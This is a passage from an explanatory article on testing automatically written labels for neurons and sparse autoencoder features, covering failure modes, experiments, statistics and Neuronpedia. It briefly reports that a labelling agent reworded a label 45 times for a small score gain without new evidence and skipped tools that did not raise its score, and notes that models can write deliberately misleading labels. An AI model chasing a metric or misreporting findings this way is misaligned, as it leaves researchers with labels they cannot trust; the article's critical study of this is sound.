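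On average, the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons did not activate on about a third of the inputs that matched their labels (a precision of 0.64), and half of the inputs that did activate them fell outside the label (a recall of 0.50). Within this group, higher simulation scores did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1), although a relationship would be hard to detect because the scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1.

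An example from the paper explains how a label can score so well and still be wrong. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. OpenAI's test used five passages with high activation and five random ones, so the scorer could discover the mistake only if "2001" turned up in a random passage. If a share $q$ of passages contain "2001", the probability of that is

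$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of including such a passage. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score.

The error rates are now mostly of historical interest because they are for labels of single neurons in an old model, with each label based on five excerpts. Modern pipelines use more examples and usually label SAE features.

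Some labels are too narrow because they name only one end of a scale. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six neurons that fired on the opposite of what the label described. A neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". A label about the size of a change would have covered both ends. Another neuron, with a label about the word "below", also fired on "above".

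Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a label is too broad. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". In the label "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be pizza toppings or all Italian food. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should count. Two people can check such a label against the same examples and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

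### Surface form mistaken for meaning

Components often respond to spelling, grammar or the neighbouring word. Explainers can miss these patterns and instead describe a meaning that the examples happen to share. Huang and colleagues found a neuron labelled "days of the week" that also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The days of the week that failed to activate it did not follow "on". "On Monday" and "on Facebook" have little meaning in common, so seeing both among the activating examples would be a reason to doubt the label.

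Spelling is especially hard for explainers because language models process tokens without direct access to the letters inside them. This may be why the explainer in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit missed that every token ended in "u", which a person might notice in seconds. Another label in the audit made the opposite mistake, attributing activations to the preposition "on" when they depended on nouns related to television.

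A harder case is a component that responds to a meaning, but reliably only in some forms of writing. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian was useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the alphabet can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

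The experiment went as follows:

1. Run each sentence through Gemma 3 27B and record which SAE features fire on its last token.
2. Keep the features that fire on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, which suggests that they respond to meaning.
3. Look up their labels on Neuronpedia and discard features whose labels describe grammar, language or other surface properties.
4. Count how often the remaining features stay silent on other versions of the same sentence.

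The table gives the share of cases in which a feature stayed silent.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Even rewording an English sentence stopped 7% to 15% of the features from firing. At layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the English figure, and features failed to fire on Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. A feature labeled "political leaders" fired on three versions of a sentence about Hu encouraging developing countries, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. An auditor who used this feature to monitor Serbian text could miss passages that it would catch in English, and checking only English examples would not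 reveal the problem.

Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The test included only features that fired on English and Russian, which gave other wordings in those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is fairer because neither version had that advantage. Checking only the last token could also inflate the miss rates, because a feature that fires only earlier in the sentence counts as silent.

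Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite wrote the labels, and the Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio at layer 53 was almost the same for both (1.35 and 1.36). Karne takes this as a sign that the features are at fault and not the explainer, but the agreement is weak evidence of where the fault lies. The labels only determined which features stayed in the test, and skipping that filter made no significant difference to the results, so two explainers could hardly have produced different ratios. A label such as "political leaders, mainly in English and Russian" might have described the feature accurately.

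### Output-centric features described by their inputs

Seven of the 19 failures in the audit were output-centric features. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's setup, the explainer did not receive the tokens that each feature promotes, so it had to find a pattern in the inputs. For feature 11, it found one that worked fairly well, with a detection score of 85.5%. An expert who tested the same feature labeled it as predicting a next token related to applications, but that label scored only 55%.

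Whether the automatic label for feature 11 is wrong depends on the question. It was useful for predicting when the feature fires, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the feature does to the model's output. The usual sign of an output-centric feature is that the tokens it fires on have little in common, while the words that follow them, or the tokens it promotes, share an obvious theme.

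A label can also describe the inputs correctly for a component with little effect on the output. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between two runs of the model. To test whether some neurons carry the year, for example, they would:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neurons' activations.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
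3. Check the answer. If the neurons carry the year, the model should now write 2001 instead of 2024.

The researchers used this method on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or places. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of random neurons. Labels about numbers worked better than random choice. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better than either. The model therefore used some neurons for these concepts, but GPT-4's labels were a poor way to find them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, though single SAE features can have clear effects.

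### Components that no short label fits

A short label for a polysemantic component usually describes only one of the things the component fires on. Huang and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the recall errors they inspected. The neurons fired on inputs that were unrelated to the label but still formed coherent groups. A person looking at examples for such a component sees two or more groups, only one of which fits the label. A single label broad enough to cover every group would probably be too vague to be useful.

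SAEs are meant to separate these meanings, but they can also split one concept across several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Researchers choose the number of features before training, and that number affects how finely the SAE divides a concept. A small SAE might have one feature for days of the week, while a larger one might have separate features for weekdays, weekends and Mondays. A person browsing the larger SAE would see several features with nearly the same label, each active on only part of what the label covers.

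Feature absorption produces gaps that are harder to notice. Suppose that an SAE has a general feature for days of the week with direction $d_{day}$, and that the model represents "Monday" as roughly $d_{day} + d_{Mon}$. The SAE could reproduce this with two active features, one for each direction. But a single feature with the direction

$$d_{new} = d_{day} + d_{Mon}$$

would reproduce it equally well. Training penalises activity, so it favours the solution with one active feature instead of two. The Monday feature then takes over the general feature's work on that word, and the "days of the week" feature stays silent on Mondays. The activating examples would include every other day and look convincing. A person would notice the gap only by searching for Monday or testing a sentence that contains it.

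Even accurate labels can fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 labels that researchers had written by hand for features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Only 235 of these labels were distinct, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features across 18 layers. The researchers had added notes to some of these, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", but a database that stored only the label would lose the notes.

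McCann also measured how much uncertainty remains after someone reads a label. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that share label $a$, the average uncertainty in bits is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

A unique label leaves no uncertainty about which feature it describes. A label shared by eight features leaves three bits, because choosing among eight takes three yes-or-no questions. The average here was 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven features. Identifying one of the 722 features without labels would take 9.5 bits, so the labels supplied about 70% of the information needed.

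These figures probably overstate how often features across a whole SAE share the same hand-written label. The collection focuses heavily on grammar, and most of its most common labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs. It also combines features from different layers and models, so two features can both be correctly labelled "plural nouns" without one being redundant. The paper also gives a total of 722 features, but its 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, minus one duplicate, add up to 746.

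McCann did not measure machine-written labels. The paper argues that they must coincide at least as often as human-written ones, because the human annotators had full activation data and as much time as they wanted, while explainers see fewer examples and tend to write short, general phrases. This is plausible for labels with nearly the same meaning but less convincing for exact duplicates, which the paper counted, because machine-written labels can be a full sentence long and long labels rarely match word for word.

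If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same label, detection gives both the same score, regardless of who wrote the label. A high score therefore cannot show that a label identifies one specific feature. Someone who searches Neuronpedia for a concept may get dozens of plausible results and cannot tell from the labels alone which of them the model uses for a given task.

Finally, some features seem to have no coherent theme. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped 27 features by the share of each feature's activation that fell on its most common token. The best label from any method averaged 91.6% on automatic scores for features where that share was at least half, and 76.7% where it was below a tenth. Each of these two groups contained only five features, and a feature that fires on many tokens can still have a clear meaning. In the worst cases, though, a reader sees scattered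 examples beside a label such as "function words in narrative text", which scored 39% on detection.

### The explainer's own knowledge

An explainer is a language model, and it can use its knowledge of the world to infer a pattern that the activations do not support. For example, an explainer shown "Siena", "Lucca" and "Pisa" might write "cities in Tuscany" for a feature that fires on any Italian place name. The label would be too narrow, and a person would notice the mistake on seeing "Milan" or "Naples" among the examples that activate the feature more weakly.

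The most relevant experiments are on a related technique called activation verbalization, in which a second language model receives the first model's internal activations and describes them in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the descriptions came from the activations or from the second model's own knowledge. They invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and controlled which model learned about them.

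When only the first model had learned about the people, both verbalization methods in the study got every attribute wrong. When only the second model had learned about them, the methods gave the correct answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute. Those answers could not have come from the first model, because it had never learned them. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had ten or fewer possible values, but the second model would not have reported any such values if it were describing the first model's activations faithfully.

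Li and colleagues did not test labels for neurons or SAE features. Their results apply most directly to labelling methods that also feed internal representations into the explainer, such as SAEVerbalizer and the trained explainers of Li, Guo and colleagues. In an ordinary pipeline, the explainer reads passages with the firing tokens marked, so it has less to fill in from its own knowledge. How often that knowledge distorts labels in ordinary pipelines is unknown.

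All of these failures are honest mistakes, but researchers have also shown that language models can write deliberately misleading labels.

### Why expert labels scored worse

Many of these problems look fixable with more careful work. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried this by building an agent that could look at weaker activations, write its own test sentences, inspect promoted tokens, steer the model and revise its label. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times more than Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. They also asked interpretability experts to write labels using Neuronpedia, with access to prompt testing and steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored all the labels for 27 features.

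| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

The 58% given for the experts in the post's summary is their detection score alone, while the figures beside it for the agent and the pipeline are averages. On the same measure, the experts scored about 14 points below the agent and 16 below the pipeline.

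The researchers argue that the expert labels were better and that the scorer penalised their detail. Feature 1 strongly supports this. The pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that matches the short label also matches the long one, and the two extra phrases are too rare in random text to cause many false alarms. The score most likely dropped by nearly 40 points because the scorer misapplied the longer label.

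The embedding scores also support this conclusion, but only weakly. Embedding similarity does not require a model to follow a label's conditions, and the experts were less than two points behind on this measure. However, the score matched human ratings poorly in Paulo and colleagues' study. Output-centric features also put the experts at a disadvantage. The expert label for feature 11 described an effect on the output, which detection and fuzzing do not measure.

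Alternatively, many of the expert labels may really have been worse. The evidence for their quality comes from the researchers' own criteria and manual tests, and the post reports no blind comparison by outside readers. An expert who studies a noisy feature for long enough may also describe quirks of a few examples. The label for feature 7, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, both below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The post reports that the label was accurate in manual testing, but if a capable language model could not apply it, some human readers might struggle too.

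The post also suggests that SAE features are often too messy for any short label and that all three methods are close to a ceiling. This fits the lower scores for features with widely spread activations, but it does not explain why the experts did worse than the other two methods. If messy features were the reason, the experts should have come closest to the other methods on the simplest features. But the gap was widest on the five features with the most concentrated activations, where the experts averaged 70.0%, against 91.6% for the agent and 89.5% for the pipeline. A problem with wording or with the scorer is therefore more likely than a limit set by the features.

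The scores therefore do not establish which labels were better. The scorer penalised an accurate label heavily on feature 1, but three or four published examples are too few to explain an average over 27 features. A fair comparison would have people use each label to predict activations without knowing who wrote it.

The agent's behaviour is another reason to distrust the scores as a target. It had tools for identifying output-centric features but rarely used them, because the results did not raise its detection or fuzzing scores. On feature 7 it tested four theories, then reworded its label 45 times, trying for a two-point gain, without collecting any new evidence. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring one outperformed both the agent and the standard pipeline.

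## Testing a label: examples, new inputs and interventions

A person can test a label without a scorer by watching what the component does. A sensible order is to read activating examples first, which takes minutes, then write new inputs, and finally steer the component or ablate it (set its activation to zero). Anyone who rewrites the label along the way has to test the new wording too.

### Examples from every activation level

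The first check uses passages on which the component fires, sorted by how strongly it fires. The person checking the label reads a few from each level and notes which match it. If matches become rarer as the activations get weaker, the label describes only the component's strongest activity. If a group of passages that don't match have something in common, this suggests that the label is too narrow or the component is polysemantic.

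The strongest examples can be very misleading on their own. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a system that uses SAE features as evidence to predict clinical trial results, tests whether features match a concept. On one prediction task, 46% of the SAE features passed when the test used only the passages that activated them most, and 25% passed when it also used weakly activating passages. For random directions in the model's activations, the figures were 20% and 4%. A random direction has no learned meaning, so the 20% suggests that the top passages for almost any direction can appear to share a theme.

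Reading the same number of passages from each level gives a good picture of the component, but the plain average of the results is not the label's recall. The levels contain very different numbers of passages, so they need weights:

$$\text{recall} = \sum_k w_k\, m_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of all firing passages that are at level $k$, and $m_k$ is the share of those passages that match the label. Suppose the strongest 2% of firing passages all match and 40% of the others do. Recall is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.41, while the unweighted average of the two match rates is 0.70.

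A person who tries to explain every weak activation could reject a useful label, because some of those activations may be noise with little effect on the model. It is better to keep such a label and state the activation level above which it holds. A person who reads only activating examples also cannot tell when a label is too broad, because they never see the inputs that match the label but do not activate the component.

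### Four kinds of new input

The person finds those inputs by writing new text, running it through the model and reading the component's activation on each token. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their labelling agent a tool for running four kinds of test and found it the most useful of the agent's tools. The table uses invented sentences to apply the four tests to a feature like theirs that fired on "video" in passages about recorded evidence.

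| Kind of input | Example | Result that counts against the label "video as recorded evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Should fire | "The jury watched the video of the robbery." | Silence, which suggests that the label is too broad or false |
| Should not fire | "The band released a music video today." | Firing, which suggests that the label is too narrow |
| Matched pair | "They studied the video of the robbery." / "They studied the video of the wedding." | Equal activation, which suggests that evidence makes no difference |
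| Attempt to break the label | "The referee checked the video and disallowed the goal." | Silence, which suggests that only police and court evidence counts |

The quickest way to catch a false label is to write text that fits it and check whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Text written from that label did not activate the feature, which fired on code in Dart, a programming language. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Text written from the corrected labels activated both features strongly. However, a label that is too narrow can still pass this test. If a feature fires on all Dart code, text written from the label "Dart code that imports the Flutter package" would activate it every time.

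A component can stay silent on a new sentence even when its label is right. The sentence may be too short or lack context the component needs. Starting from a real activating example and changing it a little at a time reduces this risk. The feature itself may also be unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this without using a label. A language model writes texts with the same meaning as a feature's activating examples, and the feature's sensitivity is how reliably it fires on them. Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise the study as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features. For such a feature, a new label about the same subject would also fail, so the better correction is to add to the existing label that the feature often stays silent.

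Inputs that should not activate a component are informative only if they nearly fit its label, because inactivity on an unrelated sentence is consistent with almost any label. A matched pair is more informative because its two inputs are meant to differ only in the claimed concept. However, changing one word can also change the tone or how common the phrase is, so one pair is rarely enough. For image models, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) creates matched pairs by using an image generator to remove the labelled concept from a picture, then measures how far the neuron's activation drops. A large drop supports the label, unless the edit also removed something else that affects the neuron.

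A tester can challenge a label by finding a simpler explanation and writing inputs on which the two explanations would give different results. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, 2026) applies this method to features that seemed to represent reasoning. One test inserted tokens associated with a feature into text that contained no reasoning. Another used a language model to search for counterexamples, including versions of strongly activating reasoning passages that did not activate the feature. Ma concludes that, in the settings studied, sparse autoencoders can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. For instance, a feature that fires on "therefore" would fire throughout most worked solutions, and reading those solutions would not show that the word alone was enough to activate it.

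### Finding close negatives

Random text rarely contains inputs near the boundary. In the earlier example, the component fires on 0.5% of text, and the label covers all of its firing passages and an equal number of silent ones. A sample of 100 random non-firing passages has about a 40% chance of including at least one that exposes the mistake. If the same label wrongly covers 30% of the close negatives, a sample of ten close negatives has a 97% chance of exposing it.

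Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose close negatives by their similarity to other text. A person with an embedding model can run a search of this kind:

1. Convert the activating examples and a large pool of ordinary sentences into embeddings.
2. Rank the sentences by their similarity to the activating examples.
3. Run the most similar ones through the model and keep those on which the component stays silent.
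4. Check which of them match the label. Each match is a counterexample.

Ma and colleagues also use a structured format that divides a label into parts, which suits polysemantic features better than a single phrase. Their method revises labels in a tree, so one label can lead to several alternative revisions, and each of those to further ones. This addresses a weakness of following a single line of revisions, which Parkhamchuk and Payne saw when their agent kept refining a bad hypothesis instead of starting over. Ma and colleagues report that both the format and the tree improved the labels, and that testing with close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

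Close negatives can also come from text that activates similar features, as EleutherAI suggests. Asking a language model to write them is less reliable, because it can miss the condition that matters. In EleutherAI's example, a feature fires on "stop" after "won't", and a model might overlook the "won't".

The share of close negatives that a label wrongly covers should not be reported as its error rate in ordinary text, because the search deliberately picked difficult cases. Anyone who rewrites a label to exclude some close negatives needs to test the new wording on new ones, because it was fitted to the old ones.

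### Generating inputs from the label

For an image model, a person can't simply type a new input, but an image generator can turn a label into pictures. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, a paper from the CVPR computer vision conference, built a labelling method around this idea. It has three stages:

1. Select: run a large set of images through the network and keep the neurons with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of their activations is more than ten times the median. Take the 20 images that activate each neuron most.
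2. Hypothesize: crop each image to the region that activates the neuron most and group similar crops together. For each group, use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to pick two concepts from a fixed list.
3. Verify: generate new images of each concept and measure how many of them activate the neuron strongly.

The last stage gives an activation rate for each concept:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{a(x_k) > T\}$$

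Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the generated images, $a(x_k)$ is the neuron's activation on image $k$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $T$ is set so that the neuron's activation exceeds it on only 1% of the original images.

The top images for neuron 162 of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, suggested two concepts. The activation rate was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat". More top images might not have shown which label was better, because a picture of a curly-haired dog could match both. Beards may still be relevant to the neuron, since their rate was 26 times the rate for ordinary images. The rate may have been that high because many of the generated beards were curly too. Pictures of smooth-coated dogs with beards would show whether the neuron responds to beards without a curly coat.

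On ResNet-50, a larger classifier, the concepts from the full method had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. Part of this gain comes from Ji and colleagues discarding concepts with a below-average activation rate before averaging, which would raise the figure for any method. Without the verification stage, the average was 72.9%. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the first stage, which drops neurons with no clear preference. The result still shows that verification can filter out bad labels, but it doesn't show that the method produces labels 1.5 times as accurate as those of the best earlier method.

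Generated inputs can also differ from the data the network normally receives. For a network trained on satellite images, the average activation rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for one trained on everyday scenes. The generated pictures had a different perspective and texture from real aerial photographs, so some neurons may have failed to activate because the pictures were unrealistic. A person can catch this by looking at the pictures, but not from the activation rate alone.

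### Steering and ablation

A label that passes every test on inputs may still not correctly describe the component's effect on the output. To check this, a person runs the same prompts with the component's activation at its normal level and at a changed level, then compares the outputs. If raising the activation makes the model write about a subject that the label doesn't mention, the label may describe what activates an output-centric feature rather than its effect on the output. If changing the activation makes no visible difference, the person has no grounds for relying on the label to choose a feature for steering.

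The strength of steering matters a great deal. Parkhamchuk and Payne's tool searched for a suitable strength by measuring how far steering moved the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ with steering, and $Q(t)$ is its probability without. The divergence is 0 when steering doesn't change the probabilities. In that setup, the best strength was around 2 to 3, and higher values produced gibberish. Gibberish also has a large divergence from normal text, so the divergence alone isn't enough to distinguish a useful strength from an excessive one. Reading outputs at several strengths helps, as does steering an unrelated feature by a similar amount for comparison. If steering either feature makes the text equally strange, the strangeness isn't evidence for the label.

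Ablation is most useful on inputs where the component normally fires, since turning off an inactive component changes nothing. Ji and colleagues found a ResNet-50 neuron that responded mainly to cats' eyes. When they ablated it, the network's accuracy fell mostly on cat categories. Unlike the images alone, this result supports the claim that the network uses the neuron to recognise cats.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The model may work normally without a component because others carry the same information, particularly when an SAE has split a concept across several features. The conference version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes a small steering study that barely changed benchmark results. This would be expected if the features only track words common in reasoning, but it could also happen if reasoning depends on many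 features at once. The attempts to break the labels are stronger evidence because they directly show the features firing on text without reasoning.

### One label from start to finish

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whose Neuronpedia label was about English negative contractions with "n't". The paper's system of language-model agents writes and tests its own labels, and its tests contradicted the Neuronpedia label. A person could reach the same result by hand, starting from the existing label.

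The label covers contractions such as "can't", "won't", "don't" and "isn't", so the person reading the activating examples should look for several different contractions at each activation level. If nearly all the strong examples contain "can't", the label is already doubtful.

The next step is to write sentences that should make the feature fire if the label is right. In Han and colleagues' tests, the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't". Either result alone might be due to an unusual sentence, so a matched pair is useful. "I can't hear you" and "I don't hear you" differ only in the verb before "n't". If the feature fires only on the first, "n't" alone is not the trigger.

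The agents concluded that the feature fires on the "'t" in "can't". Revising the label to match makes a large practical difference, because the original label also covered "don't", "didn't" and other contractions, which together are far more common than "can't". The feature would not fire on most text that matched the original label.

The revised label needs its own tests. In their final description, the agents reported that the feature kept firing when spelling, punctuation and line breaks changed. They also reported "occasional spillover", so the feature fires on some inputs that the label doesn't cover. The person should look at those inputs before accepting the wording, because they might be noise or might reveal a second pattern.

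One rival explanation is that the feature represents inability, whatever the wording. The person could test this by comparing "I can't see it" with "I cannot see it" and "I am unable to see it". If the feature fires on all three, it needs a broader label about inability, but a feature that fires only on "can't" would support the narrow one. Ablating the feature on sentences with "can't" would then show whether it affects the words that follow. Until that is tested, the stored label should describe only the input, for example "fires on 't in can't, not in won't or don't; effect on output untested".

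Testing can also show what a label should exclude without changing its main idea. The Neuronpedia label for one feature of Gemma 2 2B was about "multithreading synchronization", meaning code that keeps parallel tasks from interfering with each other. In Han and colleagues' tests, the feature fired on code with locks in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door". The agents wrote in their own label that ordinary uses of "lock" don't activate the feature.

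### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that the person draws 20 sentences with "can't" at random from ordinary text and the feature fires on all of them. The feature could still fail on some sentences that the sample missed. If it stays silent on a share $p$ of all matching inputs, the chance that 20 random ones all fire is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

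$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

So the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The bound shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

| Random matching inputs, all firing | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one of the 20 inputs fails, the bound rises to 22%. The same calculation works for recall, with randomly drawn firing passages in place of matching ones. If 20 of those all match the label, up to 14% of all firing passages could still fail to match it.

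The bound holds only if the test inputs are sampled at random. A person who makes up 20 sentences will tend to choose typical ones, so 20 successes are weak evidence about unusual cases. Even a random sample of sentences from a language model gives a bound only for the kind of sentence that model writes. Similarly, random sentences from English web text give no bound for Serbian, where Karne's features often did not activate. Hand-picked inputs are the best way to find failures, because a good tester can choose the cases most likely to fail, but they can't be used to estimate how common failures are.

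Another common mistake is to keep testing until the result looks good. If a person checks the evidence after every input and stops as soon as it looks favourable, the usual 95% guarantee no longer holds. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* offers a statistical method that allows stopping at any point. The method compares the model's behaviour with and without ablating a feature, and limits the share of false positives when researchers test many features at once.

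A tester can apply the same idea to a label by keeping a running total, which starts at 1. Here, a label is unacceptable if the component fires on 80% or fewer of matching inputs. After each random matching input, the tester multiplies the total by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, if the component fires, and by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, if it doesn't. If the label is unacceptable, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the tester stops. Eighteen firings in a row from the start are enough to reach 20. A test with a fixed sample size would need 14, so being free to stop early or continue requires four more inputs here. One input on which the component doesn't fire cancels roughly eight on which it does.

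### Agents that run the tests

Agents can do most of this without a person. Han and colleagues' system starts with a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four candidate labels. For each one, a language model writes a test text, a program measures the feature's activation, and a language model decides what to do next:

- accept the label if the text activates the feature as expected
- reject it if repeated tests fail
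- refine it if the text activates the feature only partly
- keep the label and write a different test if the result contradicts it, an option that Han and colleagues call "refute"

The loop ends when the system has accepted or rejected every candidate, or when it reaches its limit on rounds. The system can accept several labels for a polysemantic feature and combine them in the final description.

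Han and colleagues compared the agents' labels with those from Neuronpedia's one-pass method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 for both. Averaged over the twelve layers they tested, text written from the agents' labels activated the feature 59% of the time, compared with 30% for the one-pass labels. Some of this advantage is expected because the measure closely resembles the test the agents use to revise their labels. The measure also favours narrow labels, since it doesn't count what a label leaves out. Accuracy at predicting activations on new data, which is less open to these objections, was 71% for the agents' labels and 64% for the one-pass labels. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the deepest of the four layers they tested in that model, text written from the agents' labels activated the feature only 28% of the time.

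Zaigrajew and colleagues' LINE works in a similar way for image models. A language model is given a list of concepts with the neuron's average activation for each, and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of that concept, which are used to score it. Over ten rounds, the search can reach a concept very different from the first label. One neuron initially labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to weightlifting. A final step can suggest a broader concept, such as physical exercise. But the search favours the highest average activation, so it can reproduce the bias towards a component's strongest activity. The full list of concepts and scores is a better guide than the highest-scoring concept alone, especially for polysemantic neurons.

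Agents mainly save human time, because they can write and run dozens of inputs for a feature while a person works on something else. At the per-feature cost of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, testing a shortlist of 100 features would cost between $39 and $170. Testing all 262,144 features of a large SAE would cost roughly $100,000 to $450,000, so for now agents are suited to testing labels that someone already plans to use.

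An agent's final label can leave out the most important thing it found. In several of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent reached a correct label partway through, kept revising and ended with a worse one. The runs lasted 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, and the agent tended to lose track of early findings. Labels consistently improved when the agent could save its observations and reread them before writing the label. A person with the record of inputs and activations could also have recovered the better label.

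The record also shows how many attempts a label needed. Writing a new test after a failure is reasonable if the first text was poor, but it gives a bad label more chances to pass. If each text has a 30% chance of activating the feature and one success is enough, a bad label has an 83% chance of passing within five attempts. The label alone would look the same as one that passed the first time. A person who sees all the texts would notice the failures and could also judge whether each text matched the label, which the activations don't reveal.

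## Interfaces that show the evidence beside the label

People can test a label without programming if someone has built a page that runs the tests. The largest site of this kind is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin created in 2023. Users can now search more than 50 million features and similar directions there.

### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Every feature has its own page. In April 2026, the Neuronpedia page for feature 2878 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B had:

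- three machine labels, each with the name of the labelling method and the explainer
- the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most
- its density, meaning how often it fires (2.132%)
- a panel for activating examples, drawn from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens
- buttons for testing the feature on new text and for steering it
- a comment section

The three labels are "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". In "The train leaves at 7", the second label implies that the feature fires on "at", the third that it fires on "7", and the first that it probably doesn't fire. Typing a few such sentences into the test box is a quick way to eliminate at least one label. The promoted tokens are also weak evidence against the second label, because they are mostly short, common words such as "and", "to" and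 "for", and a feature that fires just before numbers might be expected to promote digits.

Another feature, from layer 16, has labels about characters in narratives, capitalised words, and "names or identifiers". A user could test the second label against the other two with a capitalised word that isn't a name, such as "However" at the start of a sentence. A user who saw only one label would have no hint that there was anything to check. Agreement between labels is less informative than disagreement, because the explainers may all have seen similar examples.

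Readers can tell what kind of mistake to expect from the name of the labelling method. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page identifies that method as OpenAI's 2023 procedure, adapted for newer models. Its explainer is not given the promoted tokens, so it can easily miss an output-centric feature. A newer method, np_max-act-logits, uses the promoted tokens too and writes shorter labels. Users can run it from the site.

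Some labels have scores, though none of the three for feature 2878 did. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page defines its fuzzing score as balanced accuracy over 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages, with the same proportion of tokens marked in both. The stored GPT-2 small runs that Chen examined did not match this definition, which may describe default settings that those runs did not use. Clicking on a score shows how it was calculated, which is worth checking before relying on the score.

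Not every feature has all of this. One feature of Gemma 3 27B had no label, and as of December 2025, Neuronpedia had not enabled search by custom text for Gemma 3 1B, though users could request it.

### Adding or disputing a label

In its first year, Neuronpedia relied on people to write labels. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, describes a game in which players explained neurons, with leaderboards and an item shop. They submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. A language model did the scoring, so the players' labels were not necessarily more accurate. Players competing on a leaderboard also had a reason to write whatever scored well, which may be why they did better against machine labels than Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts later did. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

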